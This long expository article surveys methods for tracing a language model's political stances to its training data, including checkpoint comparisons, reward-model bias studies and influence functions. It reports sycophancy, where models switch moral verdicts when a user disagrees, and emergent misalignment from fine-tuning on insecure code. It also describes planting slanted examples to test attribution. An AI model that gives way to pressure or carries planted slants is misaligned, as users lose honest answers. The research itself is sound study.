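Olmo 3's training data include answers from GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 models, which do not share its base model, so the number experiments suggest a weak effect at most. The effect may be stronger with prose, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered text carried preferences between model families. A company that trains a new assistant on answers from an older one built on the same base model has more reason to worry. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each training text and testing that model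 directly. To trace a political statement, researchers would therefore give the immigration questions to the teacher model as well.

### When the corpus is secret

Developers of most commercial models do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot sample or search it. They can still test for memorization by turning web search off, giving the model the opening of a newspaper editorial, and seeing whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, perhaps as a quotation on another site.

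A model's failure to recite an editorial is only weak evidence that the editorial was missing from its training data. Models reproduce only a small part of their training text, and a developer may have trained the assistant not to recite published work. With an open-weight model, the investigator can instead check whether the model assigns the editorial a higher probability than a close paraphrase. However, a higher probability could also result from common phrases in the editorial that appeared elsewhere in the training data.

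Testing whether a model can recite a thousand editorials from each side would not show the balance of political views in its training data. Models memorize repeated text more easily, so the test would detect a column that ran in 200 local papers but might miss 200 different columns. A model that can recite an editorial in favour of open borders may also have been trained on ten against them that it cannot recite.

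Public corpora may be a better guide to undisclosed training data. Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile have very similar political profiles, so a secret corpus of English web pages probably resembles them. This inference does not cover licensed books and news archives, or the instructions and ratings used in post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set leaned left far more heavily than its web pages did, and a memorization test on newspaper editorials would not have revealed that.

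## Finding the training stage at which a stance appears

The web pages and fine-tuning examples used to train Olmo 3 both lean left, so either could have taught the model to defend immigration. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator can ask successive checkpoints the same questions to find the stage at which the answers changed, then search only the data from that stage.

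### Asking every checkpoint the same questions

The Allen Institute has published versions of Olmo 3 from after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Suppose an investigator asks each version 50 questions about immigration, several times each, and the share of answers defending immigration is 50 per cent after pretraining, 72 per cent after SFT and 73 per cent after each later stage. The investigator would then look first at the SFT examples for the source of the shift.

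It is hard to ask a base model and an assistant the same question in the same way, because assistants learn from conversations with special markers between the turns, and a base model may have had little or no training on those markers. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question so that base models would answer it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" in plain text at every checkpoint, and flagged the checkpoints that failed a test with known answers. Asking the finished assistant the same questions with and without the special markers shows how much the format alone changes the answers.

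Bhatia and colleagues describe a change with two numbers. Let v(s) be the average probability that an answer on some topic takes stance s. The drift magnitude is the change in v(s) over a training stage:

M(s) = v_end(s) − v_start(s)

The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before v(s) gets close to its highest or lowest value, where "close" means within that value's 95 per cent confidence interval:

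η(s) = steps needed to get close / all steps in the stage

For example, suppose the probability of a neutral answer starts at 0.30, gets close to a peak of 0.70 after 800 of 4,000 steps, and ends at 0.60. The drift magnitude is 0.30, the change from start to end, and the drift time is 0.2, the fraction of the stage it took to get close to the peak. The drift magnitude is therefore not the rise during the first fifth of the stage, which was nearly 0.40 before the probability fell back.

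### How quickly fine-tuning changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues applied these measures to two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

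The smaller Llama 3 model's neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 during SFT on WildChat, with a drift time of 0.09. The change may have been faster, because the team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so 0.09 is roughly the earliest drift time they could have measured.

The models took much the same stances as their training examples. Among the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent were neutral, while 67 per cent of the related Alpaca examples supported the topic. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the team examined more closely, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced answers. Much of the apparent drift towards neutrality may therefore be a drift towards declining to answer, so investigators should count refusals and balanced answers separately.

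The starting values are less certain than the final ones. GPT-4o's instructions defined an answer as neutral if it neither supported nor opposed the topic, so off-topic answers from a base model would also have counted as neutral.

### When preference data matters

The team then continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 also uses, with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO uses a separate reward model and penalises the assistant for moving away from its fine-tuned version. SimPO drops DPO's comparison with the fine-tuned version and mostly stops adjusting the assistant once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

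Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization causes minimal or no drift. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 after training on UltraFeedback. But support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but "minimal" understates some of these changes.

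The team attributes the small changes to a narrow "value gap", their term for the difference in stance between preferred and rejected answers. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama 3 model when training started from its WildChat version.

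| Algorithm | Immigration, trained to support | Immigration, trained to oppose | Abortion, trained to support | Abortion, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference optimization can change a stance when the value gap is wide. The researchers describe DPO as only partly overcoming a stance that SFT had made unlikely. Their immigration result fits this description, but their abortion result does not, because opposition rose by 0.90. It must have started at 0.10 or lower and ended at 0.90 or higher.

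They attribute the differences between the algorithms to their formulas, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. But they also ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO or SimPO, so each step could change the parameters much more. The experiment therefore can't show which algorithm is most likely to change a model's politics.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3.1 acquired a preference for harmless options during the preference-training stage, DPO, after no change during SFT. The Think version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning, went through the same stages without acquiring that preference. The Instruct version's preference pairs compare chat replies, while the Think version's compare a strong and a weak model's work on reasoning tasks. An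 investigator who finds that a stance appeared at DPO should therefore read the preference pairs before attributing the stance to the algorithm.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Few companies publish intermediate checkpoints from post-training, but several release both a base model and the finished assistant. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs, three from Western companies (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese companies (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

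The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked, in English, French and Chinese, which side had acted more justifiably, (A) or (B). They also asked which side had acted less justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then give the opposite answer. Their main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed. For each question, they recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B", then averaged over both orders of the countries to cancel out any bias toward "A".

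Their score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China. A score of 0 means even odds. In English, Qwen's base model scored −0.15, which chance could explain, and the assistant scored +2.91. These can be converted as follows:

- Base: e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86, or a 46 per cent chance of siding with China.
- Assistant: e^(2.91) ≈ 18.4, or a 95 per cent chance.
- Shift: e^(2.91 + 0.15) = e^(3.06) ≈ 21.

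The odds grew by a factor of about 21. Bladon and Bent call this "an 18× shift in odds", but 18 is the ratio of the assistant's odds to even odds.

The other results are less dramatic. All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. GLM moved towards it by 1.36 and Baichuan by 0.42, while Yi moved slightly away. Only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. Six of the seven models moved in what the researchers count as the direction of the maker's country or region, but if each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight.

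A model can also move against China without favouring its own country. The French-made Mistral assistant leaned against France when asked in English (−1.46) but towards it when asked in French (+0.45). The English score is unreliable, though, because Mistral gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 9 per cent.

Qwen's preference persisted across three rewordings of the question. The model also rated an invented country called Zhaodong above one called Bretherland, so it was doing more than repeating facts about real disputes. But when Qwen had to give one or two sentences of reasoning first, its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and across 60 answers it chose China's side almost exactly half the time. The 18-to-1 figure describes an immediate one-letter answer and is weak evidence of how slanted a paragraph from Qwen would be.

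The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Bladon and Bent expect Chinese companies' preferences to be strongest. The comparison also cannot show which part of post-training caused the change, or whether anyone intended it.

### Preferences that reward models inherit

A change at the preference stage may have a cause in pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This shows exactly which one-token answers score highest, without the randomness of sampling.

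The team used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers, so the difference is one of degree.

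The team found the same split in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave these words before any instruction tuning. They also trained their own reward models using the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs on another dataset with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, reducing the difference took about 100,000 pairs. Qwen-based models still differed from both after 100,000.

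A large gap also remained in reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That group's method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and may have preserved its preferences too, so the figure isn't a general estimate of how much preference data such a bias can persist through.

The training runs are weaker evidence about pretraining than the paper's title suggests. They began with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the differences that persisted could include some that Meta and Google had added in post-training. The main evidence for pretraining is the separate comparison of the pretrained models. A preference for "freedom" over "love" also differs from a stance on a political issue such as immigration.

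Still, the result suggests why the reward models in Suyash Fulay's study scored left-leaning political statements higher even after training on factual datasets. They may have inherited the preference from the language models they were built on. A developer who used such a reward model could give an assistant a political lean that the assistant's own pretraining data did not contain.

### The average and the individual questions

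Huang and Cai studied sycophancy at 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is one model's path from pretraining to release. In 29 of them, the base model could be compared with the released one. The study isn't about politics, but it distinguishes how strongly a model shows a behavior on average from which questions elicit it. Studies of political stance often merge the two.

In one of the study's 240 moral scenarios, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". They then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark, and asked the model for a second verdict. They defined sycophancy as the probability that the verdict changes after disagreement minus the probability that it changes after a neutral remark.

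In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this figure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction examples enter the data. In Apertus, a Swiss model, it rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). K2-Horizon already gave in at its first published pretraining checkpoint. Across the 29 lineages, the figure typically changed by 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others. Post-training therefore adjusted an existing average more often than it created one.

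The individual questions followed a different pattern. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicted which scenarios made the released model give in most, after accounting for the checkpoint's answers without pressure. The base model typically reduced the remaining error by only 3 per cent. For the six released models they compared most closely, the model's own DPO checkpoint reduced it by 85 to 98 per cent, while the best predictor among assistants trained separately from the same base never reduced it by more than 44 per cent.

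Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant are built on the same Llama 3.1 base, but they responded very differently to disagreement. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the probability that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12 to 94 per cent. For Meta's assistant, it rose from 49 to 60 per cent.

A few versions of Olmo 3 skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these versions, using the base model to predict where the final model gives in removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the error. This suggests that SFT and DPO are the stages that normally change where a model gives in. However, these versions differ from the others in many ways at once, and the study does not isolate which difference is responsible.

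If political stances develop in the same way, a model could acquire its general lean before post-training but learn during post-training which immigration questions to answer one-sidedly, though this hasn't been tested. When a model's own checkpoints are unavailable, another assistant with the same base may be a poor substitute. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, its own DPO checkpoint identified the most vulnerable questions with 90 per cent precision, compared with 50 per cent for a related assistant.

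### How far the findings conflict

These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The titles have Bladon and Bent blaming post-training and Christian and colleagues blaming pretraining, but the teams varied different things. Bhatia and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data and kept the base model the same, while Christian and colleagues changed the base model and kept the later data the same. Each team found that what it varied made a difference, and both can be right. Bhatia and colleagues call SFT the dominant influence in comparison with preference optimization, and they explicitly leave pretraining to later work.

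The studies also measured different things. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 2's base and post-trained versions leaned the same way on policy. This is compatible with a finding that Qwen's base and post-trained versions differ on China, because a model could pick up a left-wing lean on welfare from web pages and a preference for China from fine-tuning examples.

Not all of Bladon and Bent's base models were neutral. Their scores ran from −0.73 to −0.15, excluding GLM, whose supposed base model may already have had instruction training. A score of −0.73 means a one-in-three chance of siding with China. Llama 3 and Gemma 4 already leaned slightly against China before post-training, which strengthened that preference. Qwen is the only clear example of post-training creating a new one.

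Researchers still disagree about whether a base model that looks neutral really is. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models' answers averaged out near the political centre, but that the models often failed to answer coherently. The paper concluded that a lean from pretraining could stay hidden until fine-tuning, even if politically neutral, taught the model to answer properly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise warns against reading scores near the middle as centrism, because a model that ignores the content of the questions also scores there.

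Suppose a base model responds to the content of only one question in ten and guesses on the rest. If it defends immigration 80 per cent of the time when it responds to the content and 50 per cent of the time when it guesses, it will defend immigration in 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 53 per cent of its answers. If fine-tuning then teaches it to respond to the content of every question, the figure will rise to 80 per cent without any new political content.

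Bladon and Bent checked that Qwen's base model put almost all its probability on "A" or "B", but this doesn't rule out guessing. A model that always chose "A" would pass the check and score zero after averaging over both orders. Their result is still some evidence against a hidden preference. A model that preferred China should get a positive score even if most of its answers were guesses, and the base model's score was slightly negative. At the top of its confidence interval, the chance of siding with China was about 51 per cent. If the base model had the assistant's 95 per cent chance of siding with China whenever it wasn't guessing, about 98 per cent of its answers would have to be guesses.

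The evidence for hidden preferences is better on questions unrelated to politics. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 across its four published training stages with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They recorded a bias when one answer made up more than 65 per cent of 30 replies. They called the bias deep if the model usually gave the same answer when the request was part of an everyday situation, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not.

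From the pretrained model to the final one, the share of requests affected by deep biases rose from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent, while the share affected by shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. After SFT, the model's top answer matched the pretrained model's in 62 per cent of the deepest cases but only 21 per cent of the shallowest. So most of the bias added by post-training depended on the wording of the request, and a test with one wording would have exaggerated post-training's contribution. It is still an open question whether stances on immigration follow the same pattern as choices of butterfly.

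Experiments with a wide value gap show that post-training can create a political stance, and it probably created most of Qwen's preference for China. For the general left-wing lean of many assistants, the better guess is that the lean starts in pretraining and post-training makes it more consistent or hides it behind refusals. That guess depends heavily on Ceron and colleagues' weighted scores for base models, which can exaggerate a lean.

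### The experiment that would decide

Bladon and Bent propose repeating their test on checkpoints from successive training stages, such as Olmo's. This would separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization, but it would not settle whether the base model had a hidden lean, because the base model might still answer inconsistently. Olmo 3's base model also learned from instruction examples during midtraining, so it isn't a baseline free of instruction data.

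A better design is to swap instruction datasets between base models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, such as departures from logical decision-making. If a bias comes from the instruction data, models finetuned on the same data should show similar biases, and if it comes from pretraining, it should stay with the base model. As the title indicates, the biases originated in pretraining and finetuning altered them.

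For immigration, researchers could prepare two pretraining corpora that differ only in whether most of the documents about immigration defend or oppose it. They could train three small base models on each corpus, from different random starts. They could then fine-tune three copies of each base model, one on instructions that defend immigration, one on instructions that oppose it, and one on instructions with no political content. This would produce 18 assistants.

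Assistants post-trained without political content would show whether a political lean comes from pretraining or post-training. If it comes from pretraining, these assistants should take opposite sides depending on their pretraining corpus, even if their base models looked equally neutral. If it comes from post-training, they should take similar positions, and models should diverge only when trained on different political instruction sets. People should write the non-political training answers, because text from another model can carry that model's preferences.

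The test also needs to distinguish neutrality from inconsistency. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) provide a usable rule in *Whose Side Are You On?*, their study of how models react to politicians' posts. They present each post to a model in five multiple-choice versions and two open-ended ones. They accept a multiple-choice stance only if at least four of the five answers match and none is on the opposite side, then check it against the open-ended replies. Applying a rule like this to every checkpoint would show whether a base model was consistently neutral or contradicted itself.

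Researchers could do this more cheaply with Qwen, because Alibaba has published the base model. They could fine-tune it and Llama 3 on a public instruction set that never mentions relations between countries, then test both on Bladon and Bent's scenarios. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models of about this size on eight graphics processors, so a university laboratory could afford it. If the new Qwen assistant scored near +2.91, the preference would have been in the base model already. If it scored near zero, Alibaba's post-training would be the likely source.

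## Attributing a statement to particular training documents

If successive checkpoints show that a model's answers about immigration changed during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an investigator still has to find which SFT examples contributed to the change. Olmo 3's SFT set contains 2.1 million examples. A word-for-word search can only suggest candidates. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output.

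### The effect of leaving a document out

Most of these methods start from the question of how an answer would change if a document had been absent from the training data. Retraining the model without the document would answer this, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that nobody can retrain a large model once for every document. An influence function estimates the effect of removing the document without retraining. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

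The estimate uses the model's loss on the answer, L(q), which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. A higher loss means a less probable answer. Assume that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over N documents, J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ). If one document z gets a little extra weight ε, training will minimise J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead and settle on slightly different parameters θ_ε. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

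∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

The slope of J was also zero at θ̂. Close to θ̂ it is therefore about H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, a table of how the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter moves. Putting this into the equation and solving gives the shift in the parameters:

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

The last step is to multiply this shift by ∇L(q), which shows how the loss on the answer responds to each parameter, and divide by ε. The result is the influence function:

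I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Training moves the parameters against the gradient ∇L(z), hence the minus sign. H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the training data. Where the average loss curves steeply, one document can't move the parameters far, because that would raise the loss on the other documents. Finally, ∇L(q)ᵀ converts the movement into a change in the loss on the answer.

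Take a model with two parameters that has written "Immigration brings workers we need". Let the gradient for this sentence be (1, 0), so that only the first parameter affects it, and let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Three training documents have these gradients:

| Document | Gradient ∇L(z) | H⁻¹∇L(z) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 |
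| C | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | +0.5 |

Document A supports the statement, because giving it more weight lowers the loss and makes the sentence more probable. Giving document C more weight makes the sentence less probable. Document B has the largest gradient of the three, but it changes only the parameter that the sentence doesn't depend on. Removing a document is the same as setting ε to −1/N. With 1,000 training documents, removing A would raise the loss by about 0.001, a relative drop of about 0.1 per cent in the sentence's probability.

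Published rankings use different sign conventions, so readers need to know which one a paper follows. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the minus sign because they report the effect of removing a document. In their paper, a positive score therefore means that the document supports the statement.

### Approximating the Hessian

The matrix H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries, which would fill about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting H is even harder because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of parameters, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes.

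More storage would not solve the whole problem, because the derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers seldom train large models that far, and the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. H may then have no inverse. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applied a standard iterative solver to the raw Hessian of a model that handles images and text. The largest influence score was 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160, so the result depended on when the solver stopped.

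The standard remedy, according to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), is to replace H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and to add a small constant to its diagonal. This substitution and added constant make the calculation stable but change what the score means. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interpret their scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

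Even the replacement matrix is too large to store, so researchers simplify it further. K-FAC treats each of the network's weight matrices separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients at the outputs. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this reduces 281 trillion entries to 34 million. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the error. Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, according to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026). They also found that surface features of the text affected the scores more than its meaning did, although overlap in wording mattered less in larger models.

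TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, compresses every gradient to a short list of numbers and estimates the curvature, H, from how those lists vary together. Gradient similarity, the option that takes the least compute, leaves H out. This can hide a document's effect. If the gradient for the sentence about workers were (1, 1), document C would score 0 without H, because its two effects cancel out. With H, it scores −0.5 and counts as a supporter.

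Much recent work tries to reduce the computing resources needed to handle billions of gradients. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (September 2026) presents a method that stores compressed gradients so that each new question doesn't require another pass through the training data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure. They briefly train one copy of the finished model towards its own answer and another away from it, then measure how much the loss on each training text differs between the copies. Their score keeps the size of the difference but not its sign, so for a political statement it would rank texts that support the stance alongside texts that oppose it, and an investigator would need to restore the sign.

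### From a sentence to a concept

An answer's gradient depends on all its words, so if a model writes "Immigration brings nurses to rural hospitals", documents about rural hospitals may score highly even if they never mention immigration. Those scores are useful for tracing the claim about nurses, but not the favorable stance on immigration.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, attribute a direction in the model's activations instead of a sentence. Researchers can often find a direction v along which a layer's activations a(x) move when a text shows some trait, such as flattery. The product f_v(x) = v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present while the model processes text x. Kowal and colleagues put the gradient of f_v where the gradient of the answer's loss used to be:

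I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

They print this formula without the minus sign. With it, a positive score means that giving the document more weight strengthens the trait.

This suits values better than matching wording does, because the same value can be expressed in many different sentences. A direction that tracked support for immigration would give similar readings for a defence of immigration that cites hospitals and one that cites asylum. But the method depends on v tracking support. If v responds to immigration as a topic, the highest scores may go to documents that discuss it from either side.

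Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Betley's group fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is a hard test for attribution because the training examples don't look like the behaviour they cause. A model's politics could in principle change in the same indirect way.

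The team used four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a judge model scored how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100. They then ranked the examples by influence and retrained without the top-ranked ones, or on those alone. Removing them lowered the score in every setting, and Concept Influence separated good examples from bad better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on the full insecure-code set gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only its most influential part gave about ten times that.

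One test question was how to take revenge, and the model's reply also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. The team grouped the influential training examples by theme using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features people can try to interpret. Ordinary influence functions identified examples with themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

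Two shortcuts avoid gradients. The simpler one, a vector filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the direction. On 1,000 examples it took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, and the two longer times exclude preparing the Hessian. But a vector filter is closer to labelling documents by content than to estimating their effect on the model. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which made the model more evil even though their content was not.

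The vector filter did best on a real collection of human-written conversations. A model trained on the 5 per cent of examples it rated safest had an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on everything, and followed instructions equally well. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the team kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10 per cent. These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale. The evidence for Concept Influence comes mainly from the artificial datasets, and none of the experiments traced a political stance.

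### Tests with a known answer

A list of influential documents usually looks plausible because people can find a connection between almost any document and an answer on the same subject. To test an attribution method properly, researchers need a case in which they already know which documents were responsible.

*f-INE* (2025) creates such a case by planting political bias. Its experiment adds 50 slanted instructions about Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning set. In one, the user asks for two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, and the answer names two, then adds that critics consider them more about optics than effective change. Models trained on such examples become more negative about Biden, so a good attribution method should rank the 50 among the training examples that most influenced that change. An investigator could plant 50 slanted answers about immigration in the same way before trusting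 a method on the real data.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed text.

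To isolate a grammatical construction from the rest of a sentence, researchers subtracted a document's influence on an incorrect version of the sentence from its influence on the correct one. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential documents contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for BM25, a standard keyword ranking method. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations they compared, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

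The results for facts were worse. At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, though this was far better than chance. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences under K-FAC named only one of the two. Many of these sentences may have contributed to the model's output, since a model that has often processed the word "Paris" is more likely to produce it. But they would still mislead someone looking for the source of the claim.

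To help trace a political stance to training documents, an investigator could also subtract each document's influence on "Immigration harms the economy" from its influence on "Immigration helps the economy". The two sentences share their topic and most of their words, so much of what remains should concern the stance. This method doesn't require finding a direction in the model's activations that represents the stance. The verbs "helps" and "harms" would still affect the scores, so the investigator should repeat the comparison with many pairs of statements.

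*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on practical uses, and no method performed best on all of them. In one task, the team mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored how well each method found them, with 1 as a perfect score. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the attribution method EK-FAC scored 0.61. When the team added safe answers, such as refusals, to the same kind of toxic request, its score fell to 0.33. The score for WildGuard, a classifier made to detect harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

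An attribution method is likely to confuse opposing stances in political text, for example by mistaking an article that rebuts a slogan for one that promotes it. Reading the documents it ranks highest would catch some of these errors, as would labelling their stances with a separate classifier.

Attribution methods did better on the benchmark's facts task. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training text, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words no longer identified the source. Attribution methods then easily beat keyword search. On the largest model, however, the best attribution method found 62.6 per cent of the relevant documents in its first 50 results, while the simpler method of comparing the model's activations for the two texts found 62.5 per cent.

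### The price of checking by retraining

Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining is the most direct test of a ranking. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, with models of 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon they set aside the sentences that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained a new model without them. They compared it with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

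Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more in every case, by an extra 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. This is good evidence that influence functions can find text that matters, at least when researchers remove it in bulk. It doesn't show that any single sentence's score is right, and Dai and colleagues say the scores need not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

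Before setting anything aside, the researchers had also found that a median of 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon itself. The models had apparently learned much of their grammar from sentences with a related structure. If models learn stances similarly, some of the text that taught a model to defend immigration may not mention immigration. It might praise free trade or tell stories about sympathetic strangers. Nobody has tested this for political stances, but a search limited to documents about immigration would miss such text.

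The validation required retraining 270 models at roughly 21 hours each, or about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. Each model had about a hundredth of the parameters of the smaller Olmo 3. Training a model that size on the same sentences would take about 100 times as much computation, and Olmo 3's real corpus is vastly larger. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate leave-one-out testing requires hundreds of retrained models. Researchers have therefore tested attribution most thoroughly on models far smaller than those whose politics people argue about.

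A suspected SFT example is easier to test in this way than a suspected web page. It also suits influence functions better, because they assume that the final parameters minimise the loss on the data under examination. After SFT and preference optimization, the parameters no longer minimise the loss on the web pages, so an investigator tracing a stance to pretraining text should apply the method to the base model, provided the base model already shows the stance.

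### Why a stance is harder to trace than a fact

A fact usually has recognisable sources. If a model names the year a country passed an asylum law, an investigator can look for documents that give the law and the year. A model's general tendency to defend immigration offers no specific statement to search for, and thousands of documents may each have contributed a little to it.

Even the support for a fact can be spread across many passages. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model recalled about 660 of the facts that its corpus covered well. The team then removed the sentences they could identify as supporting those facts and trained a new model, which failed on only 261 of them. It still recalled the other 400 or so, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or because related text made the answers predictable. A stance would probably be harder to remove this way, since there are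 more ways to imply an opinion than to state a date.

Berdoz and colleagues make a rough comparison between content and style. They took the texts that their method ranked highest for an answer, trained the model on them for a single step, and measured the change in the answer's probability. For factual sentences, the top text alone changed it by 134 per cent and the top 20 together by 77 per cent. For sentences in a literary style, the top text changed it by 98 per cent and the top 20 by 471 per cent. The exact numbers mean little, because the literary corpus was tiny and 20 random texts from it also produced a change of 43 per cent. The pattern fits the idea that a model can learn a fact from a few texts but picks up a style gradually from many, and a political lean is probably more like a style.

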